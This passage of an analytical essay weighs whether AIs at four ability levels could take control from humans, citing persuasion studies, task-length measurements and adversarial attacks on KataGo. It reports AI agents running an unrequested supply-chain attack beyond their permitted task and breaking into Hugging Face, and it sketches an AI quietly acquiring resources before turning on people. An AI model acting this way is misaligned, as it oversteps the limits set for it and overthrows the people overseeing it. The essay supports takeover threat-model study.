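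The rule about passing worked every time because it made one kind of mistake impossible, while the later repairs relied on KataGo learning to recognise danger. This difference matters for Buterin's argument because air filters and mathematical proofs are more like the rule, and an AI adviser that spots manipulation is more like the later repairs. But the attackers got around even the rule by finding another weakness, so a defence that always prevents one kind of mistake may still not be enough.

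### Four levels of ability

People who disagree about superintelligence often have AIs of very different ability in mind, so it helps to consider which arguments work at each of four levels of ability.

| Level | What the arguments support | What they don't yet support |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems | AIs can do serious damage and surprise their makers | A takeover that lasts without human help |
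| Experts in large numbers | AIs could gain control through ordinary work, if they cooperated | Methods that no human expert could find |
| Better than every expert | An AI could find plans that people would miss | Near-certainty that it would win |
| Far beyond every expert | An AI would almost certainly beat people if its position allowed it to win | That its position does allow it to win |

Real AIs may not reach these levels in order, because they can be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, as today's AIs are.

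### Today's systems

METR measures AIs by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where a task's length is how long it takes skilled people. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks couldn't be used to measure anything longer reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, 16 hours would become about 2,000, roughly a working year, after seven doublings, or 28 months. That would be a large step towards AIs that could replace experts, but completing a task half the time isn't enough for a plan in which one failure would alert everyone.

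AIs already have impressive levels of some abilities that matter for a takeover. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AIs were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This makes Buterin's worries about persuasion more urgent, but persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading a country to give up its defences.

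The AI Security Institute tested AIs on a simulated network attack in April and May 2026, and newer systems have since done more. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of the institute's runs. The attack went through software suppliers to reach targets outside the AI's permitted task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed it in 6.3 percent of runs.

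The evidence on biology is older and less alarming. Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that 5.2 percent of novices with access to AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. The trial found no benefit from AI, but so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a modest one. It used AIs from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial of 2026 models. It measured how much AI helps beginners, so it is weak evidence about an AI that directs experienced scientists or robots.

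METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face describes OpenAI's agents taking a route that nobody had planned for them. People failed to foresee what these AIs would do, but that shows very little about superintelligence, because an unexpected break-in is far easier than killing everyone, and people could still investigate the attack afterwards.

None of these results shows that today's AIs could survive without people, so RAND's fourth requirement is still an obstacle for an AI whose goals require it to keep existing. People misusing AI, or a reckless AI, could still do great harm at this level of ability.

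### Experts in large numbers

The next level requires a great many AIs that are each about as capable as the best people. Karnofsky's argument about control belongs here, as does some of the argument about unknown methods, because human experts keep discovering things that earlier experts missed. Paul Kocher found his timing attack without superhuman intelligence, and a large population of AI researchers might make many such discoveries quickly. If a billion of them each worked a hundred times as fast as a person, they could do 100 billion years of expert thinking in a year, though any experiments would still take time.

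Epoch AI also wants researchers to model this level, to learn about higher ones. Economists already reason in a similar way when they argue that AI could raise growth above 30 percent a year, assuming only that it matches human abilities.

The lower-bound argument then extends the result to more capable AIs. If AIs of expert ability would have a 30 percent chance of taking control from a certain starting position, AIs at the two higher levels should have at least that chance from the same position. If the figure were 1 percent, we could infer almost nothing about the higher levels, so a study showing that weaker AIs would succeed is much more informative than one showing that they would fail.

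One of the two conditions the argument depends on is that the AI's opponents stay the same. By the time a more capable AI exists, people may have better defences and better AIs of their own, so its chance of winning could be lower than a weaker AI's chance today. Buterin raised much the same objection to *AI 2027*.

The other condition is that the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can. KataGo is much better at Go than an amateur, but it loses to a program that an amateur can beat. A general superintelligence would probably be less vulnerable, since it could notice what a human expert does and copy it. But anyone relying on the lower-bound argument should check that the AI is stronger at the particular tasks a takeover requires, not only on average.

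### Better than every expert

Demski's claim that an AI would probably have a better plan than any of ours becomes much stronger once the AI is better than every expert at both finding plans and judging which would work.

This is still far from showing that it would win. If its advantage were worth only 100 rating points, it could expect to score 0.64 in an even contest and less with a handicap. People might still understand its plan once they saw it, even if none of them could have invented it, which would give them a chance to respond. Defences that work for a few extra weeks would help for the same reason that an extra second per move helped against Leela.

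An AI's advantage also depends on its opponents, and the most important case here is the one Lee asks about, "humans advised by the second-best AI". An AI might be 800 points better than unaided people but only 100 points better than people with a good adviser. The adviser would then reduce the AI's expected score from 0.99 to 0.64, assuming the adviser is loyal and people can follow its advice in time.

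### Far beyond every expert

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue about AIs at the highest level of ability. The comparison with Stockfish would be most persuasive if such an AI faced people who had no comparable help. They couldn't follow its reasoning, and they might not recognise its plan as dangerous even if they saw it. Defences that depend on outwitting it would be close to useless. Distance, physical barriers and a shortage of machines would be more promising, since they work the same way however clever the attacker is.

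Even a player with unlimited ability can't win from every position. In the Elo formula, the expected score approaches 1 as *d* grows, but a perfect player with only a king left can't win at chess, because a lone king can't give checkmate. So someone who is certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone has to be confident about its position as well as its intelligence.

An AI can also improve its position before anyone notices a conflict. Even if it started with almost nothing, it could earn money, gain people's trust and acquire machines, as Karnofsky describes. By the time it turned against people, it might control most of the resources and could then win with no more than expert ability.
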